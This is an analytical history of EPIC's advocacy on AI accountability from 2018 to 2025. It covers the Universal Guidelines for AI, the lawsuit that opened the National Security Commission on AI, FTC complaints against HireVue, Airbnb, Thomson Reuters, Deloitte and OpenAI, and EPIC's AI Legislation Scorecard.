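# EPIC's advocacy on AI accountability and civil rights, 2018 to 2025

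## Setting a standard and opening federal AI policy to the public, 2018 to 2020

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a non-profit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that has worked on privacy and civil liberties since 1994. It writes to Congress, comments on federal proposals and sues the government, often for documents. Several of those suits concerned software used to assess people. In a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, EPIC (2018) listed one against Customs and Border Protection over secret "risk assessments" of travellers, one against the Department of Homeland Security over a programme that looked for physical and behavioural signs that someone would commit a crime, and one against the Department of Justice over algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

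All of these are automated decision systems, a broad term for software, simple or complex, that makes a decision about a person or strongly shapes one. A recurring worry is algorithmic discrimination, the use of such a system in a way that treats people worse, in intent or in effect, because of a protected trait such as race or disability. Responsibility may lie with the organisation that builds the system (the developer) or the one that uses it on people (the deployer). An injured person's options often depend on whether a law contains a private right of action, which lets that person sue without waiting for a government enforcer.

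No general federal law covered automated decision systems in 2018. EPIC wrote its own standard and, in the same months, tried to open the government's AI policymaking to the public.

### The Universal Guidelines

EPIC led the drafting of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a page of twelve principles. The Public Voice is EPIC's project for bringing civil society groups into international policy debates. It circulated a draft for comment on 9 October 2018 and released the final text in Brussels on 23 October, to coincide with the yearly conference of data protection commissioners.

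Two of the principles are rights of individuals. People may know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it, and they may have a final determination by a human being. Eight are obligations of institutions, public or private, which must:

- make publicly known who is responsible for an AI system
- keep unfair bias and impermissible discrimination out of it
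- evaluate its purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and answer for its decisions
- ensure that those decisions are accurate, reliable and valid
- establish where the data came from, and check their quality and relevance
- assess the public safety risks of systems that control physical devices, and add safety controls
- secure systems against cyberattack
- terminate a system if human control of it is no longer possible

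The remaining two prohibit any institution from keeping a secret profiling system and any national government from keeping a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents.

Some of this is harder to apply than it looks, and the drafters explained their approach in a memorandum that The Public Voice published with the text. Taken literally, a right to a final human determination would stop a self-driving car from braking on its own. The drafters concede that nobody can insert a human decision before every automated act, but say a human must assess the outcome when a system fails. That makes the right workable but narrower, because somebody has to notice the failure first, and in their preamble the drafters describe people who cannot tell whether a decision was accurate, fair "or even about them". They similarly accept that an individual may not be able to interpret a particular decision,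 but say an explanation must be possible.

The memorandum gives assessment more force than the one-line principle does. An assessment is mainly meant to determine whether an institution should set up the system at all, and if it finds substantial risks, "the project should not move forward." The memorandum does not say who decides whether a risk is substantial, so an institution with a stake in the project could end up making that decision itself. The memorandum also acknowledges that it has no formula for fairness. It states that every automated system reflects some bias and that figures on outcomes cannot establish which biases are unfair.

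The ban on general-purpose scores, which the drafters call unitary scoring, applies only to governments. The drafters also saw danger in private scores but thought competition and regulation might limit it, whereas nothing could counterbalance a score assigned by a government. This argument depends on real competition, since a tenant gains little from a choice of landlords who all buy the same score.

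The drafters call termination the "ultimate statement of accountability". They presume that systems must stay within human control, and that a system no longer under control must be terminated. Their reading list includes books on discriminatory scoring, such as Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, but also the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, in which AI researchers addressed the risks of very advanced systems, and *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued against handing certain human judgements to machines. The text thus covered both discrimination and loss of control, and three days after its release EPIC linked the two more closely. EPIC told the National Science Foundation in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) that, in employment, the duty to terminate also applies to systems that an assessment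 has found unfair, invalid or discriminatory, which goes well beyond the wording of the principle.

Shortly before the release, EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* billed the text as "the first human rights framework for AI". That claim is hard to sustain because Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, had launched the Toronto Declaration in May 2018 to apply human rights law to machine learning, and EPIC's drafters list it among their own references. The drafters make a narrower claim in the memorandum, that some of their principles were new to such frameworks. This is easier to support, since the Toronto text concentrates on equality and non-discrimination, while the Guidelines extend to safety, security and termination. EPIC's later advocacy hints at which principles were new. According to the news log in EPIC's *White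 House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the group found nearly all of the Guidelines already present in a 2019 Council of Europe draft on AI and human rights, and asked for the addition of the bans on secret profiling and unitary scoring and the duty to terminate.

Endorsements came quickly and then levelled off. Before the release, EPIC reported endorsements from more than 150 experts and 40 organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Within days, EPIC reported over 200 individuals and 50 organisations. The count rose to more than 230 experts and 60 organisations by 11 December 2018, and to more than 250 experts and 60 organisations in 40 countries by 9 January 2019. EPIC still gave that last count in July 2021.

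Signing the guidelines was not binding, but EPIC used the text, later citing it as a standard in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and publishing a scorecard for AI bills in 2024. In *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years (2018-2023)* (2023), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) reopened the guidelines for endorsement and wrote that many of the principles had entered national law and international frameworks. That is weak evidence of influence, because the drafters traced the transparency principle to older privacy laws, including the US Privacy Act, and a later law with a similar rule could have drawn on those laws instead.

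### The petition to the White House

EPIC's campaign for public participation began before the Guidelines existed. On 10 May 2018 the White House held an invitation-only summit on "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry". More than 100 people from companies, universities and federal agencies attended, including representatives of Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The White House named no attendee from a privacy or public interest group. At the summit it announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of agency officials, to coordinate federal AI policy. The only source of advice named in the committee's charter was the "private sector". EPIC found that the official summit report did not contain the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" or "fairness". The report mentioned privacy only in an assurance that the government could open personal data to researchers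 without compromising privacy.

On 4 July EPIC and its allies petitioned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to hold a public consultation. Its partners included AAAS, the engineers' society IEEE and the US policy arm of the Association for Computing Machinery. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted six organisations and more than 80 individuals; EPIC's own figure was nearly 100 experts. As ACM SIGAI's *White House OSTP Petition* (2018) shows, the organisers cited a precedent, since OSTP had held such a consultation in 2016. They proposed six questions:

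- What harms might AI cause, and how does the country deal with them now?
- Which legal frameworks govern AI, and are they adequate?
- How could companies and agencies be more transparent about using it?
- Which technical measures could promote the benefits and reduce the risks?
- What have other countries learned?
- Which future trends should inform the discussion?

Over the summer, EPIC used a freedom of information request to obtain emails between OSTP and the National Science Foundation. EPIC (2018) reported that in one of them the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios called the summit "well received by industry and academia". In August EPIC urged senators to ask the nominee for OSTP director how the office would ensure public participation.

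The National Science Foundation published a request for information on 26 September, with comments due a month later. EPIC announced it under the heading "Following EPIC Petition", and by March 2019 was writing that it had "successfully" petitioned the White House. In the resulting research plan, however, the Select Committee on AI wrote that the Administration had directed it in August 2018 to refresh the government's 2016 plan for AI research, and that the request was the first step. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, stated in its *Federal Register Notice* (2018) that the aim was a plan that would "reflect current priorities". The August directive came a month after the petition, so the petition may have encouraged it. But OSTP had also invited comments before the 2016 plan appeared, and officials updating that plan might well have done the same unprompted.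 *National Science Foundation Seeks Comments on Artificial Intelligence*, by Hall, Brennan and colleagues (2018), lawyers at Hogan Lovells, describes the petition and the request in sequence without saying that one led to the other.

The consultation was narrower than the one the petitioners wanted. NITRD's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) asked whether the research plan should change and, if so, how. One of the plan's seven strategies dealt with the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, which gave EPIC an opening, but a plan for research funding is poorly suited to a debate about whether the law protects people. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's earlier *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was broader, seeking "a view of AI across all sectors".

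Few members of the general public responded. NITRD posted 46 responses, mostly from companies, trade associations, universities and professional societies. Four came from individuals who listed no affiliation, and EPIC was the only privacy group. EPIC asked the National Science Foundation to formally adopt the Universal Guidelines, citing cases of discrimination. Amazon's experimental recruiting software favoured male applicants because it was trained on data about past employees, most of whom were men. According to figures EPIC cited, COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their likelihood of committing another crime, falsely labelled black defendants as high risk at almost twice the rate for white defendants.

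Members of the Select Committee on AI discussed a summary of the comments in November 2018, according to the committee's *AI Select Committee Update Report* (2018). The June 2019 plan kept the seven existing strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships between the government and universities, industry and allies. It listed fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency as common themes in the responses. EPIC noted that it had recommended the Guidelines but did not claim that the government had adopted them.

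### EPIC v. AI Commission

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise the President and Congress on AI in security and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, which also included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The Commission worked in private. EPIC sought its records and access to its meetings, first through the Defense Department in February 2019 and then from the Commission itself on 11 September, and sued sixteen days later. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) counted at least thirteen meetings and more than 100 briefings.

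The case rested on two statutes. The Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to release existing records on request, subject to exemptions. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a body that advises the government to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers as it works, without waiting for a request.

Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC an emergency order in October, but on 3 December 2019 he gave it the first of two victories. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the parties disputed whether the Commission was an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. The government argued for a functional test that would exclude bodies without substantial independent authority. McFadden relied on the text of the act, which covers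 any "establishment in the executive branch", the same words Congress had used to create the Commission. Congress had also expressly exempted a different commission from the act in the same law, which showed that it knew how to make such an exemption.

The government then used this defeat to argue that the Commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected the argument on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Congress had widened the definition of "agency" in 1974, but only for the Freedom of Information Act, so a body could be an agency for records requests and still lack the authority that makes it one under other statutes. This was true of the Commission because it could only review and recommend.

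EPIC still needed a way to enforce the open-meetings law, because the district court had held in an earlier case that the law contains no private right of action. EPIC brought three claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agencies, and also sought mandamus, an order compelling officials to perform a clear legal duty. McFadden dismissed the three claims because the Commission was not an agency as that statute defines the term. Courts grant mandamus only when the plaintiff has no adequate alternative, and the dismissal left EPIC without one. McFadden held that EPIC was entitled to an order requiring timely notice of meetings, public access to them and open records.

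The Commission had released the first 105 pages of records in January 2020. In March the court set a pace of 800 pages a month, and by the end of February 2021 the Commission had made fourteen releases, which EPIC posted and summarised. The records include emails about a footnote attacking the European Union's data protection law, an internal report on China with the line "Mass surveillance is a killer application", and an outside presentation praising AI tools for screening job applicants.

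The Commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, seven weeks after the second ruling, and streamed it live. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) linked the opening directly to the court's decision. The connection between EPIC's action and the result is much clearer here than with the petition. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that public access came while it could still matter, because the Commission's final report was not due until March 2021. By the time it opened its meetings, though, the Commission had already written an interim report and a first set of recommendations in private.

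Such a lawsuit would probably have failed against the Select Committee. The open-meetings law exempts committees made up entirely of permanent federal employees, and the Select Committee consisted of agency officials, so EPIC could demand its records but could only request a seat. After the petition, the public had a month to comment on a research plan but could not see how officials weighed the comments. The lawsuit won court-backed access to deliberations, but only at one temporary body. The two sides settled the rest of the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

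Public access to the Commission's work did not produce the policy EPIC wanted. In written comments, EPIC had urged the Commission to propose "express, binding limits on the use of AI". The final report recommended risk and impact assessments for federal AI systems, an independent auditor and a task force to study legal restrictions, but by EPIC's account it contained no binding limits for Congress to enact.

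## Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about automated decisions

EPIC could act against companies without a new AI law because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the act. Private parties cannot sue under it, but anyone may send the FTC a complaint.

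A complaint to the FTC is only a request. It does not start a lawsuit, and the agency does not have to investigate or reply. If the FTC investigates and finds "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it may bring an administrative or court case, as National Law Review explained in an article on one of EPIC's complaints. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell whether officials are pursuing a complaint or have set it aside.

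EPIC had some reason to think complaints worked. In April 2018, it and other consumer groups complained that Facebook was scanning photos for facial matches without the consent of the people in them. In July 2019, the FTC found that Facebook had misrepresented how far users could control their facial data, and EPIC (2019) later wrote that its complaint had contributed to the FTC's settlement with Facebook. However, Facebook was already under a 2011 FTC order, which gave the agency specific commitments to enforce, while EPIC's complaints about automated decisions had to rely mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act.

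### The tests under Section 5

Deception, the simpler charge, covers material claims or omissions that are likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It also covers claims that a company makes without a "reasonable basis".

A practice is legally unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

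The test appears in 15 U.S.C. 45(n), which also allows the FTC to consider "established public policies" along with other evidence. Those policies "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair.

EPIC relied heavily on public policies, particularly its own Universal Guidelines and the AI Principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD principles call for people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

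The OECD Principles can reasonably be called public policy because the United States endorsed them, although they are a recommendation and bind no company. The case for the Guidelines is much weaker, since EPIC's own project published them and EPIC cited endorsements from experts and organisations, not governments. EPIC at first distinguished between the two, calling the OECD Principles "established public policies" and the Guidelines only "recommended standards" on its case page, *In re HireVue*. By 2022 it was using the stronger label for both, without naming any government that had adopted the Guidelines. Under the statute, even the OECD Principles can support a finding but cannot be its main basis. The complaints therefore depend on how well EPIC proved deception or injury.

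### HireVue

On 6 November 2019 EPIC filed a complaint about HireVue, a Utah company that scores job applicants from video interviews and games. HireVue claimed to measure traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence". HireVue said 10% to 30% of a score came from facial expressions and the rest from language. Applicants could not see their scores or find out how the software had produced them.

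EPIC wrote that more than 700 employers relied on these assessments. That figure seems to be HireVue's total number of corporate customers, which is how EPIC described it three months later. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) reported that more than 100 employers had used the AI assessments on over a million candidates.

The deception charge depended on the meaning of "facial recognition". According to EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), HireVue assured applicants that it did not "use facial recognition technology or track facial features for identity recognition purposes." HireVue maintained that its software did not try to identify anyone. EPIC cited an FTC definition that also covers technologies that analyse a face to predict expression or emotions, as HireVue's software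 did.

By that definition the denial was false, but the legal question is what a reasonable applicant would have understood it to mean. EPIC's case page ends the quotation at "technology", which makes the denial look broader than it was. If the omitted closing words about identity apply to the whole sentence, HireVue was telling the truth. An applicant could still easily have concluded that the software ignored faces, so EPIC had a reasonable but not certain case.

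EPIC then argued each part of the unfairness test:

- **Injury:** applicants lost privacy and job opportunities, and had to spend resources finding other openings.
- **Avoidability:** hundreds of employers used HireVue, and applicants could not opt out or meaningfully challenge a result.
- **Benefits:** HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for collecting biometric data, and employers had long had other ways to assess people.

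The argument on avoidability is the strongest of these. On injury, EPIC had no figures for how many people the software had wrongly rejected. It pointed out that HireVue built its models on data about an employer's top performers, which can perpetuate past bias. MIT Technology Review noted that most companies would not release their data, which made bias very difficult to prove. On benefits, EPIC put the burden of proof on HireVue, but the FTC would also have had to consider the lower costs and faster hiring that The Washington Post said were attracting employers.

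HireVue did not answer the newspaper's request for comment, but it said elsewhere that it used "world-class bias testing". The FTC confirmed to Bloomberg Law that it had received the complaint but declined to say more.

On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it would stop relying on facial analysis. EPIC (2021) reported that the company acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern". HireVue continued to analyse speech, intonation and behaviour, so applicants still received a secret score.

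The complaint probably contributed to this decision, but how much is unclear. In its announcement, EPIC mentions no FTC action in the intervening 14 months. Criticism had also begun before EPIC filed. The Washington Post published a critical report in October 2019, and seven articles on EPIC's list of news about the complaint predate the filing. Illinois had also passed a law, effective in January 2020, requiring employers to tell applicants how AI video interviews work. The complaint gave journalists a formal accusation to report, and EPIC lists about 30 articles from the day of filing onwards. That publicity may have influenced the decision more than any fear of the FTC.

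Illinois applicants could also sue without relying on a regulator, because the state's biometric privacy law, unlike Section 5, contains a private right of action. In the class action *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc*, applicants accused the company of using their facial geometry, which the Illinois law regulates.

### The petition for an AI rule and the Airbnb complaint

A complaint deals with one company at a time. In February 2020, EPIC filed its *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, which requested FTC rules that would apply more broadly. The FTC can issue trade rules that define unfair or deceptive practices in advance, and breaking one normally violates Section 5. Before it can begin making a rule, the FTC needs reason to believe that the practices are "prevalent", either because it has already issued orders against them or because it has information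 showing a widespread pattern.

EPIC argued that a rule would make enforcement easier and give the FTC an answer to companies that say they had no fair notice of what the law forbids, as the laboratory LabMD did in a data security case. As evidence of a pattern, EPIC cited HireVue and Clearview AI, which had built a face-search app from billions of images collected without consent. It also cited surveys on the spread of AI in business, including one in which 37% of organisations used AI in some form.

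Those surveys show that AI was common but not that unfair uses of it were. The petition also asked for a rule requiring accountability, transparency and fairness without drafting one. EPIC quoted FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in support, but she had described this type of rulemaking as "slow and imperfect". As with HireVue, the FTC confirmed receipt and declined further comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020).

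In August 2022 the FTC took a first step towards a rule on commercial surveillance by issuing a notice that covered algorithmic error and discrimination. It had not proposed a rule by January 2025, when Lina Khan stepped down as chair.

EPIC's complaint about Airbnb, also from February 2020, had a weaker factual basis than the one about HireVue. Airbnb told customers that it scored every reservation for risk. It had also acquired Trooly, which had a patent on software for rating a person's "trustworthiness" from sources such as social media posts. The patent lists traits including "badness", narcissism and psychopathy, and describes adjusting a person's score based on their associates' scores. EPIC's *In re Airbnb* presents all this as Airbnb's practice. But a patent only describes what a system could do, and EPIC had acknowledged in its petition a few weeks earlier that Airbnb's actual use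 of Trooly's capabilities "remains a secret".

EPIC added a claim against Airbnb under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile reports on people's character or reputation to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and to disclose the contents on request. The act applies to companies that prepare these reports for third parties, so Airbnb could have replied that it scored customers for its own use.

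In August 2022 Airbnb announced "anti-party technology" to block bookings that seemed likely to lead to parties. EPIC's *Supplemental Letter* urged the FTC to investigate both this technology and the earlier system. EPIC warned that one factor, the distance between the guest and the listing, could keep people who live in mostly minority areas from renting in certain places. The letter mentions no FTC response to the original complaint.

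### Thomson Reuters' Fraud Detect

EPIC had much better evidence for its next major complaint. In 2021 it learned that Washington, D.C., was using software to look for fraud in public benefits, and it began requesting records from D.C. and several states. The investigation took three years. Grant Fergusson, who co-wrote the complaint, told StateScoop (*Nonprofit behind FTC complaint about automated fraud-detection software*) that companies had often written the contracts and included little about their data or algorithms. Illinois withheld documents as "proprietary and confidential", and D.C. had no records of accuracy testing. In September 2023, EPIC published its wider findings, based on a sample of 621 state AI contracts, in *Outsourced & Automated*.

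EPIC filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* on 3 January 2024. It targeted Fraud Detect, software that Thomson Reuters acquired when it bought Pondera in 2020. The software combines benefit records with commercial data, including social media profiles, to produce alerts and a risk score from 0 to 100. Travelling 25 miles or more to a big-box store could trigger an alert, as could checking the balance on a benefits card 12 or more times in a year.

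EPIC reported that Thomson Reuters provided the system to agencies in at least 42 states, and news reports repeated this as the number of states using it. The number actively using it may be smaller, because many of the 42 come from cooperative purchasing agreements, which let agencies in several states buy from a shared contract. EPIC named four states, plus D.C., where the company ran the system for benefits agencies.

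The main evidence on errors comes from California. In December 2020 the state's unemployment agency hired Pondera to review 10 million claims. Pondera flagged 1.1 million as suspicious, and the state suspended benefits for all of them. More than 600,000 of the flagged claims, or 54%, turned out to be legitimate.

EPIC converted this into a misleading "accuracy rate" of 46%. The figure covers only flagged claims and excludes the 8.9 million that Pondera passed, so the system's overall accuracy could have been far higher. EPIC also generalised from one review in one state when it told the FTC that the company's fraud findings are "more often than not incorrect". The result was still unacceptable, because over half of the people who lost their payments should have kept them.

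State agencies made the final decisions, so EPIC needed a legal theory that applied to the vendor. It argued that Thomson Reuters had given agencies the "means and instrumentalities" for unfair practices, which the FTC also treats as a violation. It again invoked the Fair Credit Reporting Act, this time with strong evidence from the company's website. Thomson Reuters marketed Fraud Detect there for unemployment insurance and food assistance, but stated on the same page that customers could not use it to establish eligibility for government benefits.

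EPIC was less convincing on the benefits of the software. It estimated that the contracts cost about $31 million and suggested that this probably exceeded any savings. But StateScoop reported that pandemic relief programmes lost hundreds of billions of dollars to fraud, so preventing even a tiny fraction of it would have covered the cost of the software. A better argument would have been that agencies can investigate suspicious claims without first cutting everyone off.

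Neither StateScoop's interview nor its news report, *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint*, includes a reply from Thomson Reuters. Jon Coss, Pondera's former chief executive and by then a vice president at Thomson Reuters, had defended secrecy about such systems as a way to thwart fraudsters.

EPIC (2024) wanted an order like the one the FTC had just obtained against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. EPIC asked the FTC to require testing and independent audits of Thomson Reuters's system, written explanations for people the system had flagged, and deletion of data and models that the company had obtained or used improperly.

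### Deloitte's Medicaid system in Texas

Four weeks later EPIC joined the National Health Law Program, a public interest law firm, and Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and equity, in a complaint about Deloitte. *Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024) concerns the software that determines who qualifies in Texas for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. The three groups supplemented it in October 2024.

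States had paused their yearly Medicaid eligibility checks during the pandemic and resumed them in 2023, which in Texas meant reviewing about six million people. Federal law requires a state to try first to renew each person's coverage from data it can already obtain. Texas managed this for 2.9% of people, compared with a national average of 32%. The others had to complete a renewal packet, and the system automatically ended coverage for those whose documents it did not register in time. Texas staff reported that about 68,000 people wrongly lost coverage in May 2023 and did not get it back until August. They also estimated that over 5,800 women lost coverage before the end of the two months they were entitled to after giving birth.

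Texas may have been partly at fault, because the state runs the programme and its policies, rather than Deloitte's software, could have caused the low renewal rate. The groups' better evidence was that specific errors recurred. Deloitte's system in Tennessee wrongly left newborns without coverage in 2019, and the Texas system did the same in 2023. This recurrence also strengthened the groups' case on the third part of the unfairness test, because Deloitte could have checked, at a reasonable cost, all its systems for an error found in one of them, and nobody benefited from leaving the error in place.

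The deception claim was more novel. Some enrollees received notices saying they had failed to submit documents that they had submitted. The groups argued that such a notice is a deceptive statement by Deloitte, because people reasonably believe it and may not appeal. If the FTC accepted this argument, a vendor could be liable for deception whenever its software sent someone a false reason for a decision. The groups asked the FTC to stop Deloitte from using the system for Medicaid decisions until the company had an effective programme for testing and monitoring it.

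### OpenAI

EPIC's complaint about OpenAI, dated 29 October 2024, is easily confused with one that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) filed in 2023. Futurum Group's *CAIDP Files Complaint with FTC Against OpenAI's GPT-4* identifies CAIDP's president as Marc Rotenberg, who had led EPIC when it filed the HireVue complaint. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023) asked the FTC to halt the release of GPT models until OpenAI had the necessary safeguards. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI later that year. CAIDP announced this as "Following CAIDP Complaint", which gives the correct order of events but does not establish that the complaint caused the investigation.

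EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) acknowledged the FTC's existing investigation of OpenAI and tried to widen it. EPIC believed that the FTC was concentrating on OpenAI's own conduct and paying too little attention to products that other companies build on its models. One example was Doc Maker, a custom chatbot in OpenAI's store. Files that people uploaded to it ended up on the developer's servers, where other users could access them. Another was Snapchat's My AI, which was available to millions of teenagers. EPIC argued that OpenAI was responsible for many of the errors because outside developers could not correct the underlying model.

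EPIC documented privacy problems with particular products, but some of its warnings about discrimination were more speculative. For example, to support the claim that banks using OpenAI's models could harm low-income people of color, it cited a Brookings article from May 2019, a year before OpenAI gave outside developers access to its models.

The unfairness test also applies differently to ChatGPT's users, who can choose not to use it, than to people whose personal data OpenAI collected from the web, who had no such choice. Calli Schroeder of EPIC said in the press release (EPIC, 2024) that "hypothetical benefits do not outweigh the actual harms". That claim is hard to defend when, by EPIC's own count, about 100 million people used the product every week. In the complaint, EPIC argues more carefully that consumers would keep the benefits if OpenAI collected data and managed risks more responsibly.

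The FTC was willing to act on narrower claims about AI. That autumn it proposed an order against DoNotPay, accusing the company of misrepresenting its AI system as equivalent to a human lawyer. EPIC (2024) praised the action and asked the FTC to add requirements on transparency and data collection. The FTC could compare DoNotPay's specific advertising claim with the product, whereas EPIC's complaint about OpenAI asked it to weigh the harms and benefits of an entire business.

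## What EPIC says an AI law should contain

Section 5 does not give the people in EPIC's complaints a right to sue, and only a legislature could give them one. In June 2024 EPIC published the AI Legislation Scorecard, a checklist for AI laws, and in December 2025 it and two other groups released a complete bill on chatbots.

### The AI Legislation Scorecard

Kara Williams, then a law fellow at EPIC, wrote the *AI Legislation Scorecard* after legislators in at least 40 states had introduced hundreds of AI bills. The scorecard lists three frameworks on which EPIC relied: the Online Civil Rights Act, proposed by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law; the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights; and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It does not mention the Universal Guidelines, although it repeats much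 of their content in more detail.

The ten headings are definitions, baseline requirements, algorithmic discrimination, particularly harmful uses, data minimisation, transparency and accountability, data security, unfair practices, individual rights, and enforcement. Each has a list of provisions that a strong bill should contain. The scorecard has no points, weights or pass mark. A bill earns a "bonus" for covering threats to things such as the climate, elections and critical infrastructure, and another for allowing extra damages for intentional or repeated violations.

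Two careful readers could therefore grade the same bill differently. If a bill bans algorithmic discrimination but leaves enforcement to the attorney general, one reader might find that it contains most of the items, while another might call it weak because injured people cannot sue. EPIC (2024) offered to grade bills on request, which would make the grades more consistent but also make them EPIC's own judgement.

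The launch panel included Adam Billen of Encode Justice, a youth-led group that also campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI. Another panellist, Nik Marda of Mozilla, said the scorecard showed that "we actually know a lot about how to regulate AI already".

### Which systems the law should cover

Williams defines an AI system by whether it replaces or influences human decisions, so the definition covers simple automation as well as sophisticated models. Simple software can do serious harm. One alert in Thomson Reuters' Fraud Detect depended on how often someone had checked a benefits balance. A law limited to machine learning might have missed that alert because it only required counting.

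A law should also cover systems that are not the "sole" or "controlling" factor in a decision. Otherwise, a company could escape the law by having an employee approve each result. State agencies made the final decisions on the claims that Fraud Detect flagged, so Thomson Reuters could have argued that its software was never the sole factor.

The definition of a consequential use is very broad. It covers uses that affect access to necessities such as jobs and credit, as well as any use with the potential to "meaningfully impact any person's safety or well-being", including emotional well-being and reputation. A dating app could meet that test. This breadth is a problem because some of the scorecard's most demanding requirements apply to every consequential use.

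### Discrimination and banned uses

Williams calls for a ban on developing or deploying systems that cause algorithmic discrimination, arguing that "a duty of care alone is not sufficient". A duty of care only requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. If a lender tests its software carefully and the software still discriminates against disabled applicants, the lender has probably met its duty of care but would have violated a ban. A ban is much better for the applicants because they rarely have the evidence to prove what the lender's engineers should have done. Williams does accept a duty of care for protecting personal data against breaches.

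The ban's definition of what it forbids is too loose. It covers discrimination in effect, but the Guidelines acknowledged in 2018 that figures on outcomes cannot establish which biases are unfair. US employment law lets an employer defend a practice with unequal effects as job-related and necessary. The scorecard has exceptions only for identifying or preventing discrimination and for increasing diversity or inclusion, so legislators would have to write such a defence or hope that courts supplied one. The list of protected traits also includes "income source or income level". Read literally, that would stop a bank from using software that considers whether an applicant earns enough to repay a loan.

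EPIC would ban some uses of AI however well they worked: recognising emotions or personal attributes, social scoring, one-to-many facial recognition (comparing one face with a database of many people) and deepfakes of people who have not consented. The ban on emotion recognition would probably have covered HireVue's facial analysis, and the ban on one-to-many facial recognition would have covered Clearview AI's search app. The ban on social scoring goes further than the Guidelines, which banned general-purpose scores only when governments kept them. The scorecard, which mainly concerns commercial AI, does not limit the ban to governments.

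### Audits and training data

The Guidelines left institutions largely free to judge their own systems. Williams adds independent auditors with qualifications relevant to the sector. Deployers would need audits and impact assessments at least once a year, and whenever the system, its data or its context changed materially. They would have to send the results to the enforcer without being asked. A company that failed an audit would have to report the failure and stop using the system until it had fixed the problem. If it could not remove signs of discrimination, it would have to retire the system without disrupting essential services. Only the audits would have to be independent, so a company could still write its own impact assessments.

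Before deployment, developers would also have to give deployers proof that use of the system "does not cause algorithmic discrimination". No test can prove that in advance for every employer or landlord, because the effects depend partly on who applies and how each deployer uses the results. Proof that the system had passed specified tests would be more realistic.

Companies would have to publish plain-language summaries of their audits. They could withhold only trade secrets, not other information they labeled "proprietary" or "confidential". Illinois had refused to release documents to EPIC on those grounds.

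Another rule would require companies to delete training data when training ends or within two years, whichever is sooner. This would limit the damage from a breach and stop companies from hoarding personal data, but it would also make some audits harder. If a system turned out to be biased in its third year, an auditor could read the assessments, which companies must keep for five years, but could not examine the original data. The rule would also cover non-personal data, even public-domain books. Limiting it to personal data and keeping a secure copy for auditors would preserve most of the benefit.

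### Explanation and human review

Under the scorecard, people would receive notice of a consequential use of AI early enough to opt out. Those who opted out would get a human decision and could not be worse off for opting out. Everyone else would get an explanation specific enough to show whether the decision relied on wrong or incomplete information. They could then correct the information and request human review. These rights would have helped HireVue's applicants. They would also be expensive for an employer with thousands of applicants, because it would need enough staff to assess everyone who opted out.

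The most demanding item is "Unexplainable/uninterpretable AI systems should not be deployed for consequential uses." The Guidelines' drafters were less strict, accepting that an individual might not be able to interpret a particular decision.

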